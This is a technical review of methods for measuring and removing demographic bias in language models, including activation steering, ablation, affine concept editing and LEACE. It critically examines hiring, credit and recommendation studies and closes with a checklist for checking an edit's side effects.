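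Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) used steering to test whether a model with fair outputs still contains a racial difference that could change its decisions. Gemma-3-12B decided differently for the Black and the white name in only 22 of the 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications. Of those 22 decisions, 12 favoured the applicant with one name and 10 the other.

Their vector was the average last-token activation for Black names minus the average for white names. They added it at every second layer, at strengths from 5 to 40, and subtracted it to steer the other way. This part of the study used 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applicants with white names and 31 with Black names.

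At a strength of 40, steering the 32 approved white-name applications toward the Black average at layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of them into denials. Steering denied Black-name applications toward the white average produced few approvals. The authors conclude that the model has a hidden bias in only one direction.

That comparison changes both the direction of steering and the original decision. The model denied more than two thirds of the applications, and many of these may have been so far from approval that moderate steering could not reverse them. Comparing approved applications from both groups would be fairer. The design includes this test, but the results section describes the relevant plot as showing denied applications, so the outcome is unclear. It would also help to report the change in the model's preference for approval, not only reversed decisions.

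The pattern did not carry over to other models either. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering was most effective on applications with Black names and in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two permitted answers, approval and denial, had a combined probability below one half at the layers where steering had an effect. The researchers forced each model to choose between these answers, so without checking their combined probability, they could have mistaken a broken model for a biased one.

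The difference between the groups kept growing until just before Gemma's last layer, but steering in the late layers had little effect. To test whether the late difference was only noise, Tripathy and Buckmann took vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 reversed every approval at a strength of only 10. They interpret this as evidence that the model amplifies the racial signal while learning to ignore it.

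The length of the vectors could also explain this result. The average difference is much longer at layer 46 than at layer 24, and the formula does not rescale it, so the same strength gives a much larger push. The placebo test has a similar problem. Vectors from pairs of names within one racial group reversed far fewer decisions, but they were also shorter, which shows that not every swap of names produces an equally large difference. Showing that the direction matters, and not only the length, would require a sham control using a random vector of equal length at the same layer.

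### Whether the model ordinarily uses the direction

Successful steering proves that a change along a direction is enough to change the output at the strength tested, but not that the model normally relies on that direction when it answers.

In the credit study, steering along the direction could change Gemma's decisions, but there is little sign that the direction affects them without steering. A strength of 1 corresponds to the average difference that the names themselves produce, and with that difference present, the model's decisions were almost the same for both groups. Reversing nearly all the approvals took a strength of 40. At layer 24, the natural difference is about 1% of the size of a typical activation, so a strength of 40 adds a vector about 40% as large as the activation.

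Tripathy and Buckmann also found that Gemma could act on names without any change to its activations. They had another model search for instructions that would lower the approval rate for Black names. With the most effective instruction, Gemma approved 37.6% of applications with white names and 10.0% of those with Black names. This is a more realistic risk than steering, since anyone who writes the instructions could cause it. But that instruction told Gemma to take names into account, so the result does not show that Gemma uses them under the original prompt.

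Some evidence from the dashboard study comes from ordinary use, when nobody was steering the model. Chen and colleagues saw several cases where the dashboard's wrong reading of a user matched the model's behaviour. For example, the model suggested dresses to a man while the dashboard classified him as female, although he had not stated his gender. However, the same words in the conversation could have caused both the reading and the suggestion, without one leading to the other.

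An informal experiment posted on a forum in 2026 provides much weaker evidence of the same gap between capacity and use. Steering Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B toward higher socioeconomic status raised their salary recommendations by 141%. A separate test of larger commercial models used only text. Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed an income of at least $800,000 for a user who had mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and about $85,000 for one who worked double shifts, but recommended nearly the same salary to both ($147,500 and $145,000). Since nobody examined or steered the larger model's activations, the test can't show whether it has a similar direction or would respond to steering along it.

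Two further tests would bring steering experiments closer to ordinary use. Researchers can limit the steering strength to the difference in activations that real cues produce, and check whether the answer still changes. They can also take a conversation in which a cue changed the answer and remove the activation's component along the steering direction. If this shrinks the cue's effect and removing a random direction does not, the model was probably relying on that component.

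## Removing demographic influence by projection and affine editing

Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so differences between users remain. This is one reason steering toward "no information" worked unreliably. Removal methods instead give every input the same component along the demographic direction, so any effect that differences in that component had on the model's answers should disappear.

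### A direction from two averages

Like the simplest steering vectors, the direction usually comes from a difference of group means, scaled to length one:

d = (r₊ − r₋) / |r₊ − r₋|

Here r₊ and r₋ are the two groups' average activations at one layer. As with steering, d also includes any other average difference between the two sets of inputs, such as their topics.

Suppose the group means have components of +3 and −1 along d, and a new input x has a component of 2.6. Ablation subtracts the whole component:

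x_new = x − (x · d) d

The new component is 0. Affine concept editing sets it to the midpoint between the groups, m = (3 − 1) / 2 = 1:

x_new = x − (x · d) d + m d

An input that started at −0.5 would also end at 0 after ablation and at 1 after affine editing. Both methods therefore remove the same information, and their results differ only by the constant vector m d. But 0 is one unit from the second group's mean and three units from the first's, so ablation makes every input look more like the second group than the first. If the means were +13 and +9, ablation would move every input far outside the usual range, while affine editing would set the component to 11.

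Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, introduced affine concept editing to control when models refuse requests. They argue that earlier methods treated zero as a neutral default without justification, although typical activations are often far from it. Their formula starts from the average for inputs without the behaviour:

x_new = x − (x · d) d + (r₋ · d) d + α (r₊ − r₋)

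Setting α = 0 gives the input the second group's average component, and setting α = 1 gives it the first group's. Neither men nor women represent the absence of gender, so the natural choice for demographics is α = 0.5, which again gives −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1.

The midpoint is still a convention. A model's representation of a user who has given no sign of gender need not lie halfway between its representations of men and women, and a probe with a strong default toward "male" suggests that in some models it lies closer to men. When researchers have a set of gender-neutral conversations, the average component in that set is a better target.

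### Iterative nullspace projection and LEACE

After researchers remove one direction, a classifier may still be able to predict the attribute from others. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, addressed this with iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removed the direction it used, then repeated the process by training a new classifier on what was left. They first applied the method to word embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a word. After 35 rounds, the accuracy of a linear gender classifier had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy.

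Removing ten of the learned directions lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered it only to 80.7%. But removing many directions also removes other information. When Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove gender from biographies processed by BERT, an older language model, accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

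Most of these rounds are unnecessary. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same mean activation. A linear classifier's average score for a group depends only on the group's mean activation, so equal means give equal average scores. Under the usual training losses, which are convex, variation around that average can't lower the expected loss.

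For two groups, removing the difference of means is therefore enough. A classifier usually uses a different direction. If the means differ by (4, 3) and the classifier uses the direction (1, 0), removing that direction leaves a difference of (0, 3) that the next classifier can use. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this on word embeddings. One projection along the mean difference removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

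The LEACE method, short for "least-squares concept erasure", equalises the means with the smallest possible average change to the activations:

x_new = x − W⁺ P W (x − x̄)

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, a step called whitening. P keeps only the part that correlates with the attribute, W⁺ reverses the rescaling, and x̄ is the average of all activations. LEACE is thus also an affine edit, with the overall average as its target. In the worked example, the target would be 1 if the groups were the same size, and 2 if three quarters of the data came from the first group.

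The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion about what a model relies on. Using LEACE to erase information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) at every layer of LLaMA-7B raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. A similar method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features raised it to 3.24, while erasing random directions had no effect. The method without this adjustment would have exaggerated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

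LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, but a transformer's later layers are nonlinear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can rank people by group after erasure. Suppose nine of ten women score 1 and the tenth scores −9, while nine of ten men score −1 and the tenth scores 9. Both groups average 0, yet a randomly chosen woman outscores a randomly chosen man 81% of the time.

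Retraining can also restore some of the bias that editing removed. In another test on biographies, LEACE reduced the gap in how reliably a classifier recognised the professions of men and women, from 0.198 to 0.084. After the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

### Résumé screening with realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied affine editing to hiring, where the attribute belongs to the applicant and not the user. They took 120 real information technology résumés, left out nine very long ones, and made versions of the rest that differed only in a name and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman. The model decided whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder that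 discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

With only this information, the average racial gaps were about two percentage points or less. The gender gaps were similarly small except in GPT-4o, which favoured women by about four points. The researchers then added a company's name and a description of its culture from its public careers page, and sometimes a location or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared in favour of Black and female candidates. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no" for a job at Meta. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

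When these prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, the racial gap disappeared, but it returned when the instruction to be selective was added. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the explanations. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the name and pronouns, and again found no mention of either. In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker, though their résumés were otherwise identical. Both explanations listed about 20 years of experience as a strength and the résumé's format as a weakness, but the model described Williams as worth interviewing despite the format and gave it as a reason to reject Baker.

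### What affine editing changed

The researchers could edit only the open-weight models, which had 12 to 27 billion parameters. They computed a race direction and a gender direction from an existing set of synthetic decision scenarios, averaging activations over all token positions. They divided each number in the mean difference by its standard deviation, so that numbers with a lot of unrelated variation counted less. They then scaled the result to length one. While the model read and answered, they set the component of its activations along each direction to the midpoint, at every token and layer.

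In early tests, plain ablation worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks note that Gemma-3 has exceptionally large activations. If its group means are far from zero, setting a component to zero would change the activations drastically.

The table shows results for the Meta job in percentage points. A positive gap favours Black candidates. The first two columns average over the four instructions, and the third gives the largest gap in either direction under any single instruction. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

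| Model | Racial gap before | Racial gap after | Largest single gap after | Change in acceptance rate | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 3.2 | −6.8 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.7 | +13.5 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +3.6 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 1.4 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The paper reports that the gaps after editing were typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. This is true of the averages, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out, but some single instructions left larger gaps, including one of 5.4 points in favour of women for Gemma-3 12B. The improvement is still large when the direction of each gap is ignored. For Mistral, the average size of the racial gap fell from 11.6 to 1.9 points.

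The changes in acceptance rate are harder to interpret. Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to correcting bias, but this can't explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. That model originally accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates, and after editing it accepted about 67% of both, so the edit raised acceptance rates for both groups as well as closing the gap.

In another test, the researchers removed the names and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, signalled a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates by 7.6 points. After the researchers edited the models with the same directions as before, Mistral favoured the Georgetown and Emory candidates by 1.0 points and Gemma-3 12B favoured them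 by 2.1.

The colleges may also differ in prestige, so the original gap might not be due to race. But the race direction came from unrelated scenarios that didn't mention these colleges, so the effect of editing along it suggests that the gap depended at least partly on a representation of race. A control that edits every layer along a random direction would make this more convincing, because that might also change the decisions.

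The edit covers every layer and every token. Its success suggests that the decisions depended on something along these directions, but does not show which layers or tokens mattered. Finding them would require editing one layer or position at a time.

Because of the rescaling, the edit also lacks LEACE's guarantee. Suppose the group means differ by (4, 1) and the standard deviations are 4 and 1. The rescaled direction then points along (1, 1), and removing the component along it leaves a difference of (1.5, −1.5), which LEACE avoids by reversing the rescaling. A linear probe might therefore still tell Black from White candidates after the edit. The gap in decisions had nearly gone anyway, so changing behaviour evidently does not require complete erasure.

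### Ablating the cues in film recommendations

Yan and colleagues tested ablation on implicit cues about the user, in conversations with cues for two attributes. For each attribute, they averaged the difference between cued and neutral conversations and removed any overlap with the other attribute's direction. They then edited two to six layers that had scored highest in their patching experiment:

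x_new = x − α (x · d) d

An edit of strength α changes a component of p to (1 − α)p, so α = 1 is exact ablation. The paper's main results use α = 5, which turns p into −4p, reversing the signal and making it four times as large. In the worked example, 2.6 would become −10.4 and −0.5 would become 2. The paper says that strengths above 1 go past deletion, but it still describes the results as removing the signal.

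At α = 5, ablation changed Qwen3-8B's recommendations up to 9.2 times as much as an instruction to ignore demographics (0.055 versus 0.006), measured by semantic distance from the recommendations for the targeted cue alone. The ratio is large mainly because the instruction had almost no effect. Semantic distance also increases when an edit merely disrupts the answer, so the share of films associated with the cued attribute is a better measure. The appendix reports that share at α = 1 and at the strength that worked best for each combination of model and cues.

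The table shows six of the 18 combinations, with changes in percentage points. Negative numbers mean a smaller share of films associated with the removed attribute. The "best strength" is the one that gave the lowest share of such films.

| Model | Attribute removed | Other cue | Instruction | Ablation, best strength | Ablation, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Gender | Race | +2.2 | −16.9 (α = 5) | −0.9 |
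| Qwen3-8B | Race | Age | −4.9 | −13.0 (α = 4) | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Race | Gender | −4.4 | −9.2 (α = 5) | −1.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Race | Gender | +2.5 | −3.0 (α = 2) | −1.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gender | Race | −7.6 | +1.4 (α = 0.5) | +2.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Age | Race | −7.3 | +1.8 (α = 0.5) | +2.6 |

At the best strength, the share fell significantly in seven of the 18 combinations. At α = 1, it fell significantly in only three: the two for Qwen3-8B in the table and age in Mistral, where it fell by 1.1 points. The largest of these three drops, 5.9 points, is about three of the 50 films in ten five-film lists. Mistral's drop of 16.9 points almost disappears at α = 1, so nearly all of it came from reversing the signal.

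Whether ablation works better than prompting also depends on the model. For Qwen3-8B, ablation at its best strength did better than the instruction in all six combinations. For Llama-3-8B, the instruction lowered the share by 5.4 to 7.6 points in four of six combinations, and ablation lowered it in none of those four.

Sham controls provide the best evidence that the direction matters. The first sham used a random direction of the same length. But activations usually have almost no component along a random direction, so removing it hardly changes them. Yan and colleagues therefore added a stricter sham that changed each activation by the same amount as the real edit. In a separate run on Qwen3-8B at α = 1, editing with the learned direction lowered the share of race-associated films by 6.0 and 1.8 points, while the matched sham raised it by 0.9 and 0.5 points.

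At α = 5, the matched sham also changed the meaning of the recommendations, so part of the semantic effect at that strength is general disruption. The edited lists overlapped with the originals by 76% to 89% at α = 1, but by only 39% to 59% at α = 5. The authors call exact ablation the cleaner causal test.

Even exact ablation sets the component to zero, which may not be its value in a conversation without cues. The researchers already had neutral conversations, so they could have set the component to its average value in those instead. This would have tested more directly whether the model returns to the answer it gives without the cue.

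### A learned race subspace

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) compared four racial groups, so a single difference of means was not enough. They asked Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B to decide on invented university and job applicants whose names suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or White. Their bias score is the standard deviation of the four decisions for the same qualifications, averaged over applicants and multiplied by 100. It runs from 0, when race never changes the decision, to 50.

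A low score can be misleading. Gemma's admissions score was 13.5, and an instruction not to discriminate raised it to 19.6. An instruction that rejected affirmative action lowered it to 0, but only because Gemma then admitted no one.

The researchers used *distributed alignment search*, which learns a subspace (a set of directions) from its effect on decisions. The procedure takes two applicants, s and t, and replaces the part of t's activation that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part from s:

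x_new = (I − P) x_t + P x_s

P projects an activation onto the subspace, and I − P keeps the rest. Training adjusts P so that, after the components in the subspace are swapped, the model decides as it would if applicant t had applicant s's name. For Gemma, the best subspace had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions. At the last token of layer 10, swapping these components gave the same decision as swapping the name in 85% of test cases.

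Nguyen and Tan then tried two edits. *Race projection* sets the part of the activation in the race subspace to zero, like ablation, and *race averaging* replaces it with the average over applicants, like affine editing. For admissions, projection lowered Gemma's bias score from 13.5 to 2.6, and averaging lowered it to 5.8. For hiring, averaging lowered the score from 8.6 to 5.3, but projection made the model reject everyone. Removing 500 random dimensions also made the model reject everyone in both tasks, so projection can fail just because it removes so much.

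The method worked less well for Llama. Averaging lowered its bias score for admissions from 14.2 to 9.6 but reversed the gap between Asian and White applicants. For hiring, it raised the score from 26.8 to 37.8.

The admissions subspace transferred to hiring decisions in Gemma, where averaging lowered the score from 7.3 to 2.7. It did not transfer to the same admissions information presented as a bulleted list, where the score fell from 9.5 to 3.1 but the acceptance rate dropped from about 41% to 4%. A subspace learned from lists did work on ordinary text, lowering the score from 10.9 to 6.4 with little change in the acceptance rate. The authors call this asymmetry puzzling.

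### Why one edit transferred and the other did not

Karvonen and Marks knew of these results and deliberately took their directions from different data than their résumés. Several differences could explain why their edit transferred better:

- **Size.** They changed one direction per attribute, whereas the race subspace took up about a quarter of the activation. A subspace that large probably also contains information about qualifications and the format of the prompt, which averaging would mix between applicants.
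- **Training.** Distributed alignment search looks for whatever changes a "yes" to a "no" in one kind of prompt. A difference of means over varied scenarios does not use the decision at all, so it is less likely to depend on one way of asking.
- **Position.** Nguyen and Tan edited the last token, where the model has already combined race with everything else that affects its answer. An edit at every token also changes the activations at the applicant's name, before attention carries the information elsewhere.
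- **Models and groups.** The résumé study used models of 12 to 27 billion parameters and two racial groups, compared with 2 to 3 billion and four groups.

The studies also defined success differently. Nguyen and Tan did not count a lower bias score as a success when acceptance changed a lot, whereas the résumé study counted Gemma-3 12B as a success even though acceptance rose by 13.5 points. That rise is much smaller than the collapse with the bulleted list, so the different standards can't fully explain the difference in results.

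Size and position seem the most likely explanations, but no experiment has separated them. Researchers could apply a mean-difference direction to the bulleted applications, first at the last token of one layer and then at every token in every layer. If the first edit worked, the size or training of the subspace would be the problem. If only the second worked, position would matter more.

### Choosing a method

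The most informative way to test whether a model uses a particular direction is to apply exact ablation or affine editing at one layer and compare the result with a sham edit that changes the activations by the same amount. Strengths above 1 instead show what happens when the signal is reversed.

Affine editing at every layer has the best results so far for reducing a bias in use, at least for two groups. The direction should come from varied prompts, and the target from neutral inputs if they exist. Researchers should report gaps for each instruction separately, along with acceptance rates for each group. An instruction is worth testing first because it takes almost no effort and did better than ablation in most of the Llama-3-8B comparisons. It is also one of the few options for closed commercial models.

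LEACE suits cases where a linear classifier will use the activations, or where researchers need a guarantee for more than two groups. For edits at several layers, *LEACE* recommends fitting the method one layer at a time, because each edit changes the next layer's input. If the attribute correlates with the task, as gender does with profession, erasing it can also remove useful information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a newer method, SPLINCE, that gives the same linear protection while preserving the activations' covariance with the task label.

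Iterative nullspace projection has little advantage over these methods now. A learned subspace is worth considering when a difference of means fails and the prompt will stay fixed, but researchers need to retest it whenever the format changes.

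## Checking what else an intervention changed

Karvonen and Marks' edit nearly closed the racial gap in Gemma-3 12B's hiring decisions, but it also made the model accept many more candidates. Fixing the targeted behaviour is therefore not enough to justify an edit. Researchers also need to check its selectivity, meaning how far it changes the targeted attribute's influence without changing that of other attributes, and whether the model has lost anything useful.

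### How two cues combine

An edit to one attribute is more likely to affect another if the model mixes the two. Yan and colleagues tested this with their two-cue conversations. Let v_A and v_B be the changes in activation that each attribute's cues cause on their own, relative to a neutral conversation, and let v_AB be the change they cause together. The researchers looked for the weights that gave the best fit to

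v_AB ≈ w_A v_A + w_B v_B

If the signals simply added up, both weights would be 1. For race and gender in Llama-3-8B, they averaged 0.84 and 0.80. The quality of the fit, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, averaged 0.65 across all models and pairs of attributes, compared with 0.44 when using only the better of the two single-cue vectors. Adding a second vector can never make the fit worse, but an unrelated one would barely improve it, so both cues seem to contribute.

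The fit fell to about 0.10 when the researchers took v_A and v_B from a different conversation about the same groups. Most of what adds up is therefore specific to one conversation, probably the foods and hobbies it mentions, rather than a general signal for race or gender. This also limits ablation, because ablating an average direction removes only what the conversations share.

The effects on recommendations were less additive, and the joint shift was well below the sum of the separate shifts. In Llama-3-8B, one attribute sometimes displaced the other. Replacing White-associated cues with Black-associated ones raised the share of race-associated films by 26 points when the user also gave female-associated cues, but by only 10 points with male-associated cues. Gender-associated films rose by 3 points in conversations with Black- and female-associated cues, compared with 8 to 14 points in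 the other combinations. Because there are only five places for films, an edit that removes one kind can make another more common without changing the model's internal representation of it.

### Whether an edit spares the other attribute

Yan and colleagues' ablation significantly reduced the targeted content in seven settings. In three of them, the other attribute's content stayed about the same. The table lists these three first, then three of the other four, with changes in percentage points.

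| Model | Attribute removed | Change in its films | Other attribute | Change in its films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Gender | −16.9 | Race | +0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Gender | −3.9 | Age | −0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Race | −3.0 | Gender | +0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Age | −2.4 | Gender | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Race | −13.0 | Age | −10.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gender | −3.0 | Age | −12.8 |

In Mistral, the researchers could suppress gender while leaving race intact. In Qwen3-8B, race and age fell together, and removing gender reduced age-associated films four times as much as gender-associated ones.

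The Mistral results for gender come from reversing the signal rather than deleting it, so they show only that a strong push along the gender direction can be made without disturbing race. The Llama result is the least certain of the three because its p-value of 0.02 comes from the best of several intervention strengths.

Yan and colleagues attribute the leakage in Qwen3-8B to overlapping directions. But they had already removed the overlap between the two average directions. If d is the ablated direction, e is the other attribute's direction and their dot product is zero, then

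x_new · e = x · e − α (x · d)(d · e) = x · e

The edit therefore leaves the component along e unchanged at that layer. The leakage must come from something else, such as age information that the average direction misses, or later layers that use both signals together. At strengths of 4 and 5, general disruption could also cause it. Counting age-associated films under a sham edit of equal size would test this last explanation.

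Semantic distance can't measure selectivity, because almost any change to a list moves it away from both the list for race cues alone and the list for gender cues alone, regardless of what the edit removed. Researchers need a separate measure for each attribute.

### Leakage in other experiments

Editing the user vector from belief self-distillation also changes answers about attributes the edit didn't target. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, steering Llama-3.1-8B toward a new value of one attribute changed 78% of its answers about that attribute and an average of 37% of its answers about the other 12. A fair baseline for the 37% would be the effect of random vectors on the same 12 attributes.

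Some of this movement may be reasonable. If an intervention makes a model represent a user as a university graduate, the model's estimate of the user's income may also rise. Researchers could compare that rise with the gap between its income estimates for graduates and for other users in ordinary conversations. A rise larger than that gap would be harder to defend.

In the same paper, changing the user's inferred gender from female to male lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 87%. Random directions of the same size also lowered it to 87%, so the drop isn't evidence that inferred gender affects refusals.

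Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested whether targeting one bias affected others in ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used four methods to target gender, race, religion and profession bias one at a time, and measured all four biases after each intervention. Two methods ablated a direction in the last layers, one used an instruction, and one edited the weights. Only 20.6% of the 160 interventions significantly improved the score for the targeted bias, while 31.5% of the checks on other biases showed significant harm.

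"Harm" here does not have to mean more stereotyping. The score is

L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

where L is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible sentence to an unrelated one, and S is the percentage in which it prefers a stereotype to its opposite. A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If an edit lowers S to 55 but also lowers L to 75, the score falls to 67.5, even though the model has become less stereotyped. The edits were also not very good to begin with, since ablating one layer reduced the targeted stereotypes in only 35% of runs. The study is strong evidence that a poorly aimed edit can do damage elsewhere, but weaker evidence that a well-aimed one must.

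Averages can hide such damage. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), training three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against gender bias improved the overall results for nine attributes. But in ambiguous contexts, bias about physical appearance worsened in all three models, and results for sexual orientation and disability also declined. *SteeringSafety* (2025) also found that steering Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce implicit bias could increase explicit bias.

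### Removal and concealment

After ablation, a probe along the ablated direction gives every user the same score. This confirms only that the ablation was implemented correctly, because the attribute may still be readable from the rest of the activation.

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two published methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings. One sets the component of each gender-neutral word's vector along a gender direction to zero. The other trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in a single number, which users can then leave out. Both methods greatly reduced bias along the gender direction.

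The researchers then took the 5,000 words most strongly associated with gender before the edit, trained a new classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the rest. The classifier predicted each word's original association with 88.9% accuracy after the first method, compared with 98.3% without any edit. After the second method, its accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.7% for ordinary embeddings.

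Edits that remove the gender direction leave most words about as similar to each other as before. "Nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to masculine ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A system that screens CVs could therefore learn to prefer such a cluster without using the gender direction.

LEACE is stronger than either method, but its guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers such as the one Gonen and Goldberg used.

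Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a probe could still recover the demographic after their edit. There is reason to expect that it could, because they edited the activation as it entered the normalisation step before the MLP block. In the usual code for these models, an edit there changes the MLP block's input, while the original activation continues along the residual stream unless the edit overwrites it in place.

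To test whether an edit removed demographic information, researchers record activations at the edited layer and several later ones while the edit is active. They then train new linear and nonlinear probes on these activations and test them on people who weren't in the training data. If a probe performs at chance at the edited layer but is accurate ten layers later, attention has probably brought the information back from unedited positions.

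If a probe can still recover a user's religion after an edit, the edit has failed if it was meant to hide that information from someone with access to the activations. It may still have worked if the aim was fairer decisions, as Karvonen and Marks' edit did without any guarantee of erasure. The remaining information is then a reason to repeat the behavioural test with new prompts, and again after any further training.

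### Recognising a group without stereotyping it

Complete erasure can also cause harm. Shan and Mueller point out that a model may need to recognise names from minority groups when it translates or searches text. They therefore define the goal as removing a feature's influence only where the feature is irrelevant.

Their best result for race came from ablating the autoencoder features that contributed most when Gemma-2-9B matched names to races. Measured racial bias about occupations fell by 34.2%, while accuracy at matching names to races fell only from 94.9% to 92.9%. When they instead ablated features that merely correlated with race, accuracy stayed the same and the bias rose by 23.6%. Ablation can evidently reduce or increase stereotyping with little or no change in recognition.

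The result depended on the format of the answer. In these tests, the model wrote the label after the name or occupation. When it had to write the label first, the race ablations reduced accuracy and increased bias.

In the education test, ablating the features that contributed most to predictions of education reduced gender bias by 9.7% and racial bias by 9.4%, so a researcher who measured only those two would have accepted the edit. But education bias rose by 75.5%, because the model defaulted to "Bachelor's degree" for many jobs. Before the edit, it assigned counsellors a master's degree in 75% of cases. Afterwards, it assigned them a bachelor's degree in 86%.

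Shan and Mueller also used sentences in which a pronoun contradicts the stereotype of an occupation. Accuracy on these rose from 69.6% to between 78.3% and 79.6% with all four ways of choosing which features to ablate, including one that had slightly increased gender bias in the main test. The choice of features hardly mattered, so ablating random features might also have raised accuracy.

Some edits also made the output less fluent. Ablating gender–occupation features raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, by 70.5%, while the successful race edit raised it by only 3.4%. The study shows that a model can lose some bias and still recognise groups, but it shows this only for some attributes and one format.

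### Anthropic's feature-steering study

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure off-target effects systematically. The company steered 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. It measured nine kinds of social bias with BBQ, a set of questions that a model might answer with a stereotype, and also tested the model's political opinions and general knowledge.

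Steering strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to general knowledge, and this range was the same for all 29 features. Within that range, the effects were hard to predict from a feature's label. Increasing a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9%.

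Anthropic concluded that the text that activates a feature doesn't reliably indicate what steering it will do. Researchers saw the same mismatch when they ablated race features in clinical notes. Anthropic also found that steering two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, reduced all nine kinds of bias. Its preliminary tests suggested that written instructions had about as many off-target effects as steering.

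A much larger comparison has since supported that last result. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts and measuring side effects that included social bias. If an activation method produced the target concept more strongly than a prompt did, it also caused more side effects overall. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the intended effect. When the researchers changed the language of the prompts, steering often still worked, but answers became less relevant and less fluent.

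These experiments added a concept to the output, but debiasing tries to remove an influence, so the ranking may not apply to it. In Karvonen and Marks' hiring tests, for example, editing did better than instructions. A prompt is still the right baseline, and its side effects need the same tests as an edit's.

### When adaptation is useful

Even a perfectly selective edit can be a mistake if users benefit from the behaviour it removes. Yan and colleagues give the example of a child who asks for film recommendations. Age-appropriate suggestions may protect the child, but suppressing the age direction could remove them along with stereotypes. The researchers therefore present their ablation as a diagnostic tool, not a ready-to-use fairness measure.

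Even this adaptation may be worth suppressing. The model may misjudge the user's age, for example when a parent or teacher mentions playground games. Users also cannot correct an inference they don't know about, and anyone who wants films suited to their age can state it.

The last argument is weakest for children, who may not think to mention their age. Giving an adult family films is also less harmful than giving a child a violent one, because the adult can ask again and the child may watch it. For recommendations to a likely child, leaving the adaptation in place seems the better default. The case for suppression is much stronger for salary advice or hiring, where the answer should not depend on the person's group. This favours editing the model only for particular tasks over permanently editing it for every conversation.

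Yan and colleagues' content measure cannot settle such cases because it counts every film associated with the removed attribute. Replacing a family film with a thriller improves the score even if the user is a child. Because of leakage, this is a concern even for edits that target other attributes. Removing race from Qwen3-8B also reduced age-associated films by 10.4 points, and some of these may have been suited to children.

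### A checklist before accepting an edit

- Measure every attribute the model might infer, and report each separately. Qwen3-8B's race edit looks selective until someone counts the age-associated films.
- Compare each side effect with that of a random edit of equal size, which explained the whole drop in refusals after the gender edit.
- Train a new probe on the edited activations. The probe that supplied the direction will fail whatever information remains.
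- Test whether the model can still recognise groups when a task requires it, and change the answer format, which reversed Shan and Mueller's result for race.
- Check accuracy, fluency and the full distribution of answers. A bias score alone would not show that the model now gives counsellors and teachers the same degree.
- Decide in advance which adaptations should survive, and include conversations that test them, such as a child asking for a film.
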